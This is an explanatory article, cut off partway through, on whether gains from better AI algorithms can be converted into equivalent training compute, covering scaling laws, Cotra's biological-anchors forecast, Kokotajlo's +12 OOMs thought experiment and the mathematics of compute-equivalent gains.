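# Can algorithmic progress be converted into equivalent compute?

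## Compute, performance and the curves that relate them

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in the methods for building AI systems, as opposed to growth in the computing power, or "compute", behind them. Forecasters often treat a better method as extra compute, so that a method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the compute counts as having ten times as much compute. The question is whether the two are equivalent.

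If a new method matches an old result with a tenth of the compute, then for that result it is by definition equivalent to having ten times as much compute. But people almost always buy more compute to get better results. Whether the new method is also equivalent to ten times the compute for those better results depends on the shapes of two curves, which show how performance rises with compute under the old method and under the new one.

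### Counting compute

Researchers count compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on real numbers as a computer stores them.

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and its text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out what one token costs. Running the model on it takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer calculates how to adjust every parameter, and the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

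C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training compute was about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times counts of 18 quintillion calculations (1.8 × 10^19) for GPT-1, which OpenAI trained in 2018, and nearly an octillion (10^27) for its GPT-6 Astra in 2026. That is a fifty-million-fold increase, or between seven and eight orders of magnitude.

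Developers use training compute to produce a model and inference compute each time somebody uses it. Inference takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so it overtakes training in total compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as its training data contained, as popular models do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and R&D, which includes training.

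Conversions of algorithmic progress into compute mostly concern training. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured training compute because they cared more about which systems people could produce than about the cost of running them. But developers can trade training compute against the compute used to run a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some train a small model on far more text than training efficiency alone would recommend, because a small model is cheap to run. A poor result per training FLOP is therefore not always evidence of a poor algorithm.

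### Loss and the power law

The usual measure of a language model's performance is loss, which measures prediction error. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A loss of 4.7 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 110, and a loss of 3.1 means about 1 in 22.

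When researchers train many models with the same method and different amounts of compute, the best losses tend to fall along a curve of this form:

loss = E + a × C^(−α)

E is the loss floor, the part of the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses. Some of it comes from the text itself, since even a perfect model could not reliably predict the next word after "my sister's name is". Hoffmann and colleagues therefore interpret E as the entropy of natural text, its inherent unpredictability. Compute can reduce the rest of the loss, a × C^(−α). The constant a sets the overall size of this part, so doubling a doubles it at every amount of compute. The scaling exponent α sets how fast it shrinks, since each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^(−α).

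For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small language models of a modern design on web text and fitted a curve to the results, with E = 1.9, a = 86.2 and α = 0.093. With those constants, the formula gives the following losses.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Improvement from the last tenfold increase | Typical probability of the right token |
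|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 4.70 | – | 1 in 110 |
| 10^17 | 4.16 | 0.54 | 1 in 64 |
| 10^18 | 3.73 | 0.44 | 1 in 42 |
| 10^19 | 3.37 | 0.35 | 1 in 29 |
| 10^20 | 3.09 | 0.28 | 1 in 22 |

Each further tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before and takes ten times as much additional compute. The step from 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP takes a thousand times more compute than the step from 10^16 to 10^17 and yields about half the improvement. The experiments went no higher than about 10^18 FLOP, so the last two rows are extrapolation. Halving the removable part of the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is about 1,700 times for α = 0.093.

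Small changes in α matter a great deal here, and α is hard to estimate. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of about 0.050 for training compute. They fitted a curve with no floor, although they acknowledged that performance would have to level off before the loss reached zero. Leaving out the floor distorts the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) took six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same amount of text, and fitted loss against model size with and without a floor. The exponent changed by nearly a factor of two, and the average squared error of the fit changed by almost a factor of ten. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a pure power law is a straight line and a power law with a floor gradually flattens, but over a short range the two can easily look alike.

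Estimates of the floor also differ. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partially reconstructed their data, refitted the formula and got about 1.8. The floor should vary with the text used, which explains some of the spread across the literature, but these two estimates come from the same experiments.

Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise what happens without supplying a complete causal mechanism. Kaplan and colleagues found that some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, which is impressive for any empirical regularity but does not guarantee that the trends will continue beyond that range.

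### What counts as an algorithm

Each of these curves belongs to a particular algorithm, a word that covers more here than it does in ordinary computer science. It includes the architecture (the layout of the network's calculations), the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) and the rest of the training recipe, such as the schedule for shrinking those adjustments. Most researchers also include the choice of training data. For this reason, one post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, where contributors speak for themselves and not for the institute, uses the term "software progress" instead, and argues that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

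Two architectures come up often in this subject. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard choice for language before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. The Transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's large language models, processes the tokens of a passage in parallel and uses an operation called attention to let each token draw directly on earlier ones.

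The models in the table above were Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same data and found a = 39.7 and α = 0.067. With that exponent, halving the removable part of the loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute, compared with 1,700 for the Transformer. The architecture therefore changed both constants, although the estimate comes from small models and depends on how well the experimenters tuned each design.

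An algorithm also includes the choice of how to divide training compute between model size and data. Since C ≈ 6 × N × D, a larger model must be trained on less text if compute is fixed. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and this better division of compute let it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

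The mathematics of that rule also shows where the single curve in C comes from. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their losses to a formula with separate terms for model size and data. Writing p and q for its two exponents, it is:

loss = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

A/N^p is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^q is the penalty for having finite training data. With C fixed, shrinking one penalty enlarges the other. At the split that minimizes their sum, N is proportional to C^(q/(p+q)) and D to C^(p/(p+q)). Both penalties are then proportional to C^(−pq/(p+q)), so the formula reduces to the simple curve with α = pq/(p+q). The fitted values p = 0.34 and q = 0.28 give α ≈ 0.154.

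A developer who uses a worse split therefore gets a worse curve from the same machines, and that curve may not be an exact power law. Comparing algorithms by their exponents makes sense only when everything else stays the same. The exponent of 0.154 is not directly comparable with the 0.093 in the table, because Gundlach and colleagues used different text and cut it into tokens differently.

### Halving times and the wish for one unit

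A simple way to state algorithmic progress is to fix a target level of performance and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. The halving time is how long that compute takes to fall by half. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated a halving time of about 8 months for the period from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, and left out later refinements.

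If the compute requirement halves every T months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. A halving time of eight months gives a factor of 2.8 a year, or 64 over four years. Errors in T also compound. Ho and colleagues gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. Over a decade, a 5-month halving time would cut the requirement about 17-million-fold and a 14-month one about 380-fold.

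Hernandez and Brown held performance constant to get round the difficulty of measuring progress in machine learning. Computer scientists can judge a sorting program by how its number of steps grows with the length of the list. Machine learning has no equally clear measure of how hard a problem is, so researchers usually report progress as higher scores, in units that can't be added together. Comparing gains can be misleading even within a single unit. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89 to 94. Both are gains of five points, but the first cuts errors by a factor of about 500 and the second by slightly less than half.

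Compute is much easier to measure. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of the compute behind well-known AI results, called algorithmic innovation and data difficult to track but compute "unusually quantifiable". It estimated the training compute of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, in two ways. Counting the operations in the network gave about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the days of training and an assumed utilisation of one third gave about 5 × 10^17. The close agreement is partly luck, since OpenAI claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three, but that margin is small for quantities that span many orders of magnitude.

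Compute also grows along a trend that forecasters can extend. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for the most advanced language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

Knowledge has no natural unit of this kind, so nobody can say how many units of insight separate the LSTM from the Transformer, or how many more researchers will produce next year. But a forecaster can ask how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one (the new method's compute-equivalent gain), or restate a future training run as the compute it would take with the methods of 2020 (its size in 2020-equivalent FLOP). If that conversion holds, growth in compute can be multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If compute grows by a factor of 5 each year and the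 compute required for a given result falls by a factor of 2.8, the combined growth is a factor of about 14 a year. The forecaster can then extend this single trend to estimate when it will reach the amount of compute a future system might need.

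## Stating the needs of future AI in 2020-equivalent FLOP

The compute that a future system might need is the hardest number to estimate in such a forecast, because nobody has built the system. The best-known estimate is from Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), stated the need as the FLOP that would be enough with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls the report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s.

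Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Filan (2021) interviewed Cotra about the report in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, where she quantified this change as economic growth ten times faster than today's, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. A transformative model is a single trained model that would have this effect once people were running many copies of it. Her median date for such a model was about 2050.

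Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report divides the forecast into two questions: how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when somebody will be able to afford that much. Algorithmic progress comes under the second question, along with cheaper chips and bigger budgets. A better algorithm therefore has the same effect in the forecast as a price cut, which is legitimate only if the two are interchangeable.

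### What "with 2020 algorithms" means

AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used more compute in training than any other model Cotra knew of in 2020. Its training run took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Her central estimate for a transformative model was roughly 10^35 FLOP, a trillion times more. Nobody could have bought that much compute in 2020, so the estimate is necessarily hypothetical.

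She described to Filan a situation in which a very large amount of computation was "just dropped on us today". She assumes that for some amount in the range suggested by biology, researchers could work out within a few years how to train a transformative model. The report specifies about two to five years of trying and assumes the researchers have whatever data and training environments they need.

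The allowance of a few years gives researchers time to redesign their training methods to suit the compute budget, but not to wait for decades of new ideas. Without it, the question would be whether code that existed in 2020 would produce a transformative model when run on a bigger machine. The answer would almost certainly be no, since nobody had written code for a machine like that. Because of the time limit, Cotra considered some possibilities less likely. She doubted, for example, that anyone could design a network as compact as the human genome in a few years.

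"2020 algorithms" therefore means whatever the researchers of 2020 could have devised in a few years with the hypothetical machine to work on, which is vaguer than a list of published methods. Elsewhere in the forecast, Cotra assumed that the compute needed halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, so two to five years of ordinary progress would reduce it by a factor of 1.5 to 6. That is tiny compared with a factor of a trillion. But researchers with a trillion times more compute could run experiments that their real counterparts couldn't, so they might learn much more than usual.

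### The six anchors

Cotra had no transformative models to measure, so she took her reference points from biology. Each of her six anchors is a hypothesis about which biological quantity best indicates the compute required. She gave each a probability and assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that all six were too low.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median need (2020 FLOP) | Weight |
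|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to about age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback about every half-minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback about every nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
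| Long horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback about once a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | – | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors come from simple multiplication. Cotra took the brain to perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, so a billion seconds of growing up comes to 10^24 FLOP. She multiplied this by a thousand, partly because machine learning already uses far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. She then discounted the lowest values, reasoning that some company would already have trained a transformative model if so little compute were enough. This moved the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. For evolution, she treated the average ancestor as something like a nematode worm, with 10^21 alive at any time and each performing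 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

The three horizon anchors carry 65 per cent of the weight between them and come from a formula:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it handles as much material as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value was 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. D is the number of data points needed, which she expected to grow roughly as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon, the length of time the model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A language model gets feedback on every word, while a model learning to run a research project might have to work for months before getting any. In the formula, a thousandfold longer horizon requires a thousandfold more compute, and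 Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

Brains and genomes were the same in 1960 as in 2020. When Filan raised this, Cotra agreed that somebody could have made much the same argument in 1950 or 1960 and arrived at the same central number. The horizon anchors depend on 2020 mostly through the assumption that the model needs ten times as much compute as the brain. Cotra arrived at that factor by comparing human inventions with natural ones, such as cameras with eyes. She judged that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse, but took off one order of magnitude because a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does.

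A tenfold larger model needs about a hundred times more training compute, since it also needs more data. The date in "2020-equivalent FLOP" therefore rests on a loose judgement about how far engineers lagged behind evolution in 2020. Cotra made her probability distribution so wide that shifting it by ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would change little. That is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it also means that the unit itself is uncertain by at least that much, before anyone converts anything into it.

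### The discount for better algorithms

Cotra distinguished two kinds of algorithmic progress. Steady progress comes from researchers gradually improving architectures and training methods, which reduces the compute required somewhat each year. A breakthrough makes a task broadly feasible when it was previously impossible or would have taken an enormous amount of compute.

For steady progress, Cotra assumed that the compute required would halve every two to three years under most of the anchors. Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the training compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. They also cited progress in software for solving a standard set of optimisation problems, where running time on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. An older survey by Katja Grace, *Algorithmic Progress in Six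 Domains* (2013), covered areas such as game playing and factoring numbers. Cotra did not examine it in detail but relied on a colleague's reading, which put the halving times at 13 to 36 months.

Cotra's figure of two to three years is deliberately slower than most of this evidence suggests, for reasons reproduced in Astral Codex Ten. Researchers had been working directly on the narrow, well-defined benchmarks in these studies. Nobody can work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model when no such model exists, so improvements have to carry over from other tasks. Progress might also have to come on several partly separate problems at once, such as vision, language and the control of movement. These are sensible reasons to expect a slower rate, but they don't establish how much slower. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any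 other major part of the model, and that many readers would want to change her figures. The retrospective attributes the forecast's late date mainly to this term.

Cotra also expected progress to run out, so she modelled it as a logistic curve, which rises at a constant percentage rate at first and then levels off at a cap. The caps and halving times differed between anchors. The last column below shows how far the compute required would fall by 2040 if progress continued at the initial rate until it reached the cap.

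| Anchor | Halving time | Cap on total reduction | Reduction by 2040 at the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 50-fold |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 100-fold |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 1,000-fold |

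Progress on a logistic curve slows well before it reaches the cap, so the reductions in her forecast were smaller than the last column suggests. The caps had almost no evidence behind them. She told Filan that she had "basically made up" the points at which progress would run out. She varied them because she thought an approach that already needs little compute is probably closer to the best it can be. The caps mattered less than the halving times, because progress only ran out after about 2060, later than her median date.

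Cotra modelled breakthroughs differently. She let the probability that none of the six anchors would be enough fall from 10 per cent to 3 per cent by 2100, and divided the difference among the anchors. A breakthrough in her model therefore makes it more likely that one of the anchors applies, but does not change the conversion rate between old and new FLOP.

During the interview, Cotra removed each kind of progress from her spreadsheet. Without steady progress, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 fell from about 20 per cent to 12, and the probability by 2100 from about 80 to 60. When she held the chance that no anchor works at 10 per cent, the probability by 2100 fell only to 70, and the probabilities for earlier decades barely changed. The forecast depended mostly on steady progress, which Cotra thought was right because, in her view, breakthroughs could bring the date forward but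 were not necessary. She also pointed out that anyone who gives her basic premise a probability of only 10 per cent can get no more than 10 per cent for this century from the model.

### One new FLOP for N old ones

Suppose that a transformative model would need 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods, and that the requirement halves every 2.5 years. Between 2020 and 2040 it halves eight times:

10^35 / 2^8 = 10^35 / 256 ≈ 4 × 10^32 FLOP

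A developer with 4 × 10^32 physical FLOP in 2040 would then have 10^35 in 2020-equivalent FLOP. Dividing the requirement by 256 gives the same date as multiplying the developer's compute by 256. If the cap were only 100-fold, as it is for the short-horizon anchor, the requirement could never fall below 10^33 FLOP.

Stripped of its details, the assumption is that one FLOP in a later year is worth N FLOP in 2020, and that N grows smoothly with time. With a constant halving time of h years:

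N = 2^((year − 2020)/h)

This can hold even if each algorithm runs into diminishing returns as people add compute, so long as researchers keep replacing it with something better and the replacements raise N at a predictable pace. That is a fairly modest assumption, since plenty of technologies have improved at a steady rate through a series of quite different designs.

But the formula depends only on the year, so it gives the same N whether the FLOP are for recognising photographs or for automating scientific research, and whether the developer has a thousand of them or 10^35. Hernandez and Brown measured the gain at the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012, while Cotra needed the gain at a level of performance that no method had reached. Her slower halving times allow for some difference between the two gains, but using them still assumes that there is a number to adjust.

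Her figures did not quite fit the simple version. In the table above, N in 2040 is about 50 for the lifetime anchor and about 1,000 for the evolution anchor, so she was already forecasting larger gains for the approaches that needed more compute. She did so because she saw more room for improvement there, but she had no measurements of how gains change with scale.

Going from the long-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one reduces the median requirement from 10^38 to 10^31 FLOP, or by seven orders of magnitude, whereas steady progress could reduce the long-horizon requirement by at most four. Cotra described several ways of shortening the effective horizon, such as having people reward intermediate steps or breaking a long task into short pieces of reasoning. She thought these were more likely to work in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and acknowledged that a more accurate model would make short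 horizons more probable over time.

So a change in how people train a model could be worth far more than the smooth term allows for. Cotra told Filan that she could have represented breakthroughs as probability moving between anchors, with the lifetime anchor rising, for example, from 5 per cent in 2020 to 50 per cent in 2080. She left this out because she would have had to invent the path the probability followed, and because she didn't think it was important. Those reasons are understandable, but N is smooth in her forecast partly because the forecast excludes the largest possible jumps.

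### Twelve more orders of magnitude

The philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo thought people could form a sensible opinion about 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and offered a way to do it in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). (OOM is short for order of magnitude.) He imagined that in 2016 every computer in the world became a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. The deep learning boom still happens over the next five years, but DeepMind uses 10^35 FLOP instead of the 10^23 it really used on AlphaStar, and OpenAI also uses 10^35 FLOP instead of what it used to train its language model GPT-3. He then asked how likely it is that transformative AI appears by the end of 2020.

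Kokotajlo sketched five possible projects. One, OmegaStar, is AlphaStar made ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain. He estimated that it would need at most 10^30 FLOP to match AlphaStar at StarCraft. Its developers would then train it for as long on each of the 30,000 games in the Steam online store, bringing the total to about 10^34 FLOP. They would use the remaining compute to train it to predict the text of the internet, the hidden parts of pictures and the next stretch of a video. The hope is that a network this large would stop learning each game separately and pick up skills that work across all of them.

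Skunkworks uses the compute for engineering. NASA had already flown antennas designed by an evolutionary search, in which a program varies a design, simulates the results and keeps the best. In Kokotajlo's version, each simulation uses a million times more compute, and the program tries 1,000 variants of a design over 1,000 generations. Those three numbers multiply to the full trillion. Kokotajlo suggested that Skunkworks might help to design nanomachines or make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, though he said he wasn't sure it would be a big deal.

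The other three are just as extravagant. One trains a Transformer with 10^17 parameters and builds it into a kind of automated bureaucracy that runs for 100 million calls at a time. Another breeds intelligent creatures in a virtual world. To fit the budget, it would have to use a millionth of the compute that evolution did, which Cotra estimates at 10^41 FLOP. The last simulates human brains neuron by neuron and searches through ten billion variations for one that learns.

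Kokotajlo gave a 90 per cent probability that this much compute would produce something transformative, and said he would put it at 99 if he did not defer at all to people who disagreed. Cotra's distribution has its median at roughly 10^35 FLOP, which amounts to a probability of 50 per cent. Kokotajlo estimated that moving from 50 to 80 per cent brings the median year forward by about a decade, from around 2050 to around 2040.

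A reviewer commenting beneath *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* praised the question but found the projects unconvincing because they "describe inputs, not outcomes". Skunkworks, for example, would use a trillion times more compute for engineering simulations, but its description doesn't include what they would achieve. The reviewer also calculated that developers could have tried the automated bureaucracy at a smaller scale with GPT-3's budget, using about 1,600 generations instead of 50,000. Without some link between compute and results, nobody can tell whether 1,600 is too few or 50,000 is enough. Kokotajlo conceded that he could have argued more for the outcomes, but said that his main aim had been to make an existing disagreement more precise and that he had been wary of publishing detailed designs for powerful AI.

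The review is right about the evidence, but the thought experiment does give the unit a meaning, because "10^35 2020-equivalent FLOP" refers to a situation people can picture and bet on, even if nobody could ever settle the bet. It doesn't guarantee that every future system's needs can be stated in that unit, and some critics of the report suspect that 2020 methods might fail with any amount of compute.

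The five projects also use very different algorithms. At 10^23 FLOP the best method of 2020 might be a Transformer, while at 10^35 it might be a simulated evolution that would fail with less compute. The reference algorithm behind a 2020-equivalent FLOP is therefore whichever 2020 method does best with the compute available, and it need not have a single scaling exponent. Researchers have measured compute-performance curves for particular methods at the budgets available to them. The forecast depends on the 2020 curve at budgets about twelve orders of magnitude larger, where people can estimate performance only by judgement.

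## When a better algorithm is worth a fixed multiple of compute

Cotra's forecast uses one number for how many 2020 FLOP a later FLOP is worth. To measure such a number, researchers estimate how much compute an old method would have needed to match a result achieved with a new one.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues called this ratio the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They were comparing techniques applied after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, and needed a common unit for results on different benchmarks. To calculate the gain, they take a model trained with compute C, apply the technique and measure its performance. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is their estimate of the compute that a model without the technique would need to perform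 equally well. Both models should make the best possible use of their compute, since otherwise a badly planned training run can inflate the gain.

In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 candidate solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the best. This system outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than 26.

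In that case somebody had already trained the larger model, but often nobody has. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares optimisers by training models with each one at a series of budgets. It draws straight lines between the baseline's results and finds the budget at which they reach the new optimiser's loss. Past the largest baseline run, it extends the last line. If the new optimiser beats the baseline at the largest budget, no baseline run has reached its loss, so its gain there always depends on the extension.

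Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. The old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C/f(C). If f(10^18) = 10, the new method needs 10^17 FLOP to match the old one at 10^18 FLOP.

This version starts from the old method's budget and calculates how much compute the new method saves. The 2023 definition starts from the new method's budget and calculates how much extra compute the old method would need. Davidson and colleagues consider the two equally valid and note that they give different values if the gain varies with scale.

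Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain over a chosen reference algorithm. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) writes it as software times physical compute. The gain here has to be the extra-compute version, because effective compute is the amount of compute the old algorithm would need to match the actual run. The gain also depends on how performance is measured. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that any definition of effective compute has to specify a performance metric, such as loss.

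The reference algorithm needs to be defined just as carefully. Hernandez and Brown imagined scaling up the models of 2012 with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". They had first considered what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the result. Cotra's unit is much closer to that idea, because she allows researchers a few years to redesign their methods. Those researchers would probably improve on the published algorithms, so a gain measured against the published algorithms is likely to be larger than the gain she needs for her forecast.

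### The same curve, shifted sideways

Suppose the new method is worth exactly k times as much compute at every scale. Then for every C:

loss_new(C) = loss_old(k × C)

On a graph with a logarithmic compute axis, multiplying compute by k moves a point a fixed distance to the right. For a better algorithm to be worth a fixed multiple k of compute, its curve must therefore be the old algorithm's curve shifted left by that distance, which is one order of magnitude for a tenfold gain. The curves can have any shape, as long as it is the same for both.

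For power laws with a floor, this means that the floors must be equal and so must the exponents. Setting the two losses equal and subtracting the floor gives:

a_new × C^(−α) = a_old × (k × C)^(−α)

The C on each side cancels, which leaves:

k = (a_old / a_new)^(1/α)

Because α is small, small reductions in a are worth a lot of compute. With α = 0.093, the exponent Gundlach and colleagues measured for their Transformers, reducing a by 10 per cent gives a gain of about 3.1, and reducing it by about 6 per cent gives a gain of 2.

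An algorithm with a constant gain can improve the loss by less at larger amounts of compute. In the table of Transformer losses near the start, going from 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP reduced the loss by 0.54, and going from 10^19 to 10^20 reduced it by 0.28. A new algorithm with a constant gain of 10 would therefore improve the loss by 0.54 at 10^16 FLOP and by 0.28 at 10^19. It would save 90 per cent of the compute in both cases, though someone who looked only at the losses might conclude that its advantage was shrinking.

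*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares its own architecture, NESTOR, with a mixture-of-experts Transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It proves that if the two have the same scaling exponents, NESTOR's compute gain stays constant even as the difference in loss goes to zero. The fitted exponents agreed to three digits, and the measured gain was between 1.13 and 1.29 with no trend over four scales. This is decent evidence that one improvement was worth a fixed multiple of compute over the range tested.

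An improvement produces parallel curves if it makes every parameter and every token more useful by a fixed factor. In the formula with separate penalties for a finite model and finite data, suppose a new method makes each parameter as useful as two old ones and each token as useful as three. The old method could get the same loss with twice the parameters and three times the data. Since training compute is proportional to parameters times data, that takes six times the compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues assume this in their main model, where progress multiplies the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data but doesn't change the exponents. They also tried versions with different or changing exponents, which fitted their data about as well, so the fit is little evidence for or against the assumption.

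Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a theoretical reason to expect parallel curves. They argue that the exponents of current language models come from generic mechanisms that don't depend much on the data or architectural details. Loss falls with the cube root of training time, for example, and in inverse proportion to the width of the network. If they are right, better designs and data would change only the coefficients, so improvements within the current family of models should have roughly constant gains. But they also hope that researchers will find families with better exponents, and the curves for those families would not be parallel to the current ones.

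### Unequal exponents

The value of many improvements in ordinary computing depends on the size of the job. Sorting a list of n items takes about n² steps with a simple method and about n × log₂ n with a better one such as quicksort. For a thousand items, that is a million steps against about 10,000, a reduction of about 100-fold. For a million items, the reduction is about 50,000-fold, so quicksort's advantage can't be stated as a multiple without giving the length of the list.

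The same thing happens with training if the new method has a larger scaling exponent. Suppose the floors are equal. By the definition of f:

a_old × C^(−α_old) = a_new × (C/f)^(−α_new)

Solving for f gives:

f(C) = (a_old / a_new)^(1/α_new) × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the constant k. Otherwise, the gain is a power law in compute. If the old exponent is 0.08 and the new one is 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2, or tenfold for every five orders of magnitude of compute. The table assumes a gain of 10 at 10^18 FLOP.

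| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Compute with the new method for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^13 | 1 |
| 10^18 | 10^17 | 10 |
| 10^23 | 10^21 | 100 |
| 10^28 | 10^25 | 1,000 |

The two definitions now give different answers. The new method saves a factor of 100 on a run that would take 10^23 FLOP with the old one. But a developer who uses 10^23 FLOP with the new method gets a result that would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old one, a gain of about 316 by the extra-compute definition. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who takes one kind of gain from a study and treats it as the other would be off by a factor of three.

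Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives a gain of 2 at both 10^15 and 10^25 FLOP as an example of scale independence, and a gain that rises from 2 to 1,000 over the same range as an example of scale dependence. By the formula, that rise requires only that the old exponent be about 0.73 times the new one. This is close to the ratio of 0.72 between the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured for LSTMs (0.067) and Transformers (0.093).

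If researchers knew that a gain was scale-independent, they could measure it once on small models. They usually don't know this, so they have to test at several scales and extrapolate. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports the gain as a function of compute for this reason. Its best design's advantage over a standard Transformer grew with scale and reached 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP.

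A scale-dependent gain can also look like a series of new inventions. Suppose developers adopt the new method in the table, never improve it, and increase their training compute by a factor of 5 each year. Their gain over the old method would grow by a factor of 5^0.25, or about 50 per cent, every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to make use of them, so capability eventually stalls if compute stops growing. In the conventional model, capability is the quality of algorithms multiplied by training compute, so improving either one raises capability even if the other stays fixed.

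A single multiplier can still be a reasonable approximation over a short range. With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, one extra order of magnitude of compute changes the gain by a factor of 1.6, which is small next to the other uncertainties in most forecasts. But AlphaStar's training run and Cotra's central estimate are twelve orders of magnitude apart, and over that range the gain would change by a factor of about 250.

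### Crossing curves

In the table above, the gain is 1 at 10^13 FLOP. Below that it is less than 1, so the new method is worse than the old one. Two power laws with equal floors and different exponents always cross somewhere, although the crossing may be at a scale that doesn't matter in practice.

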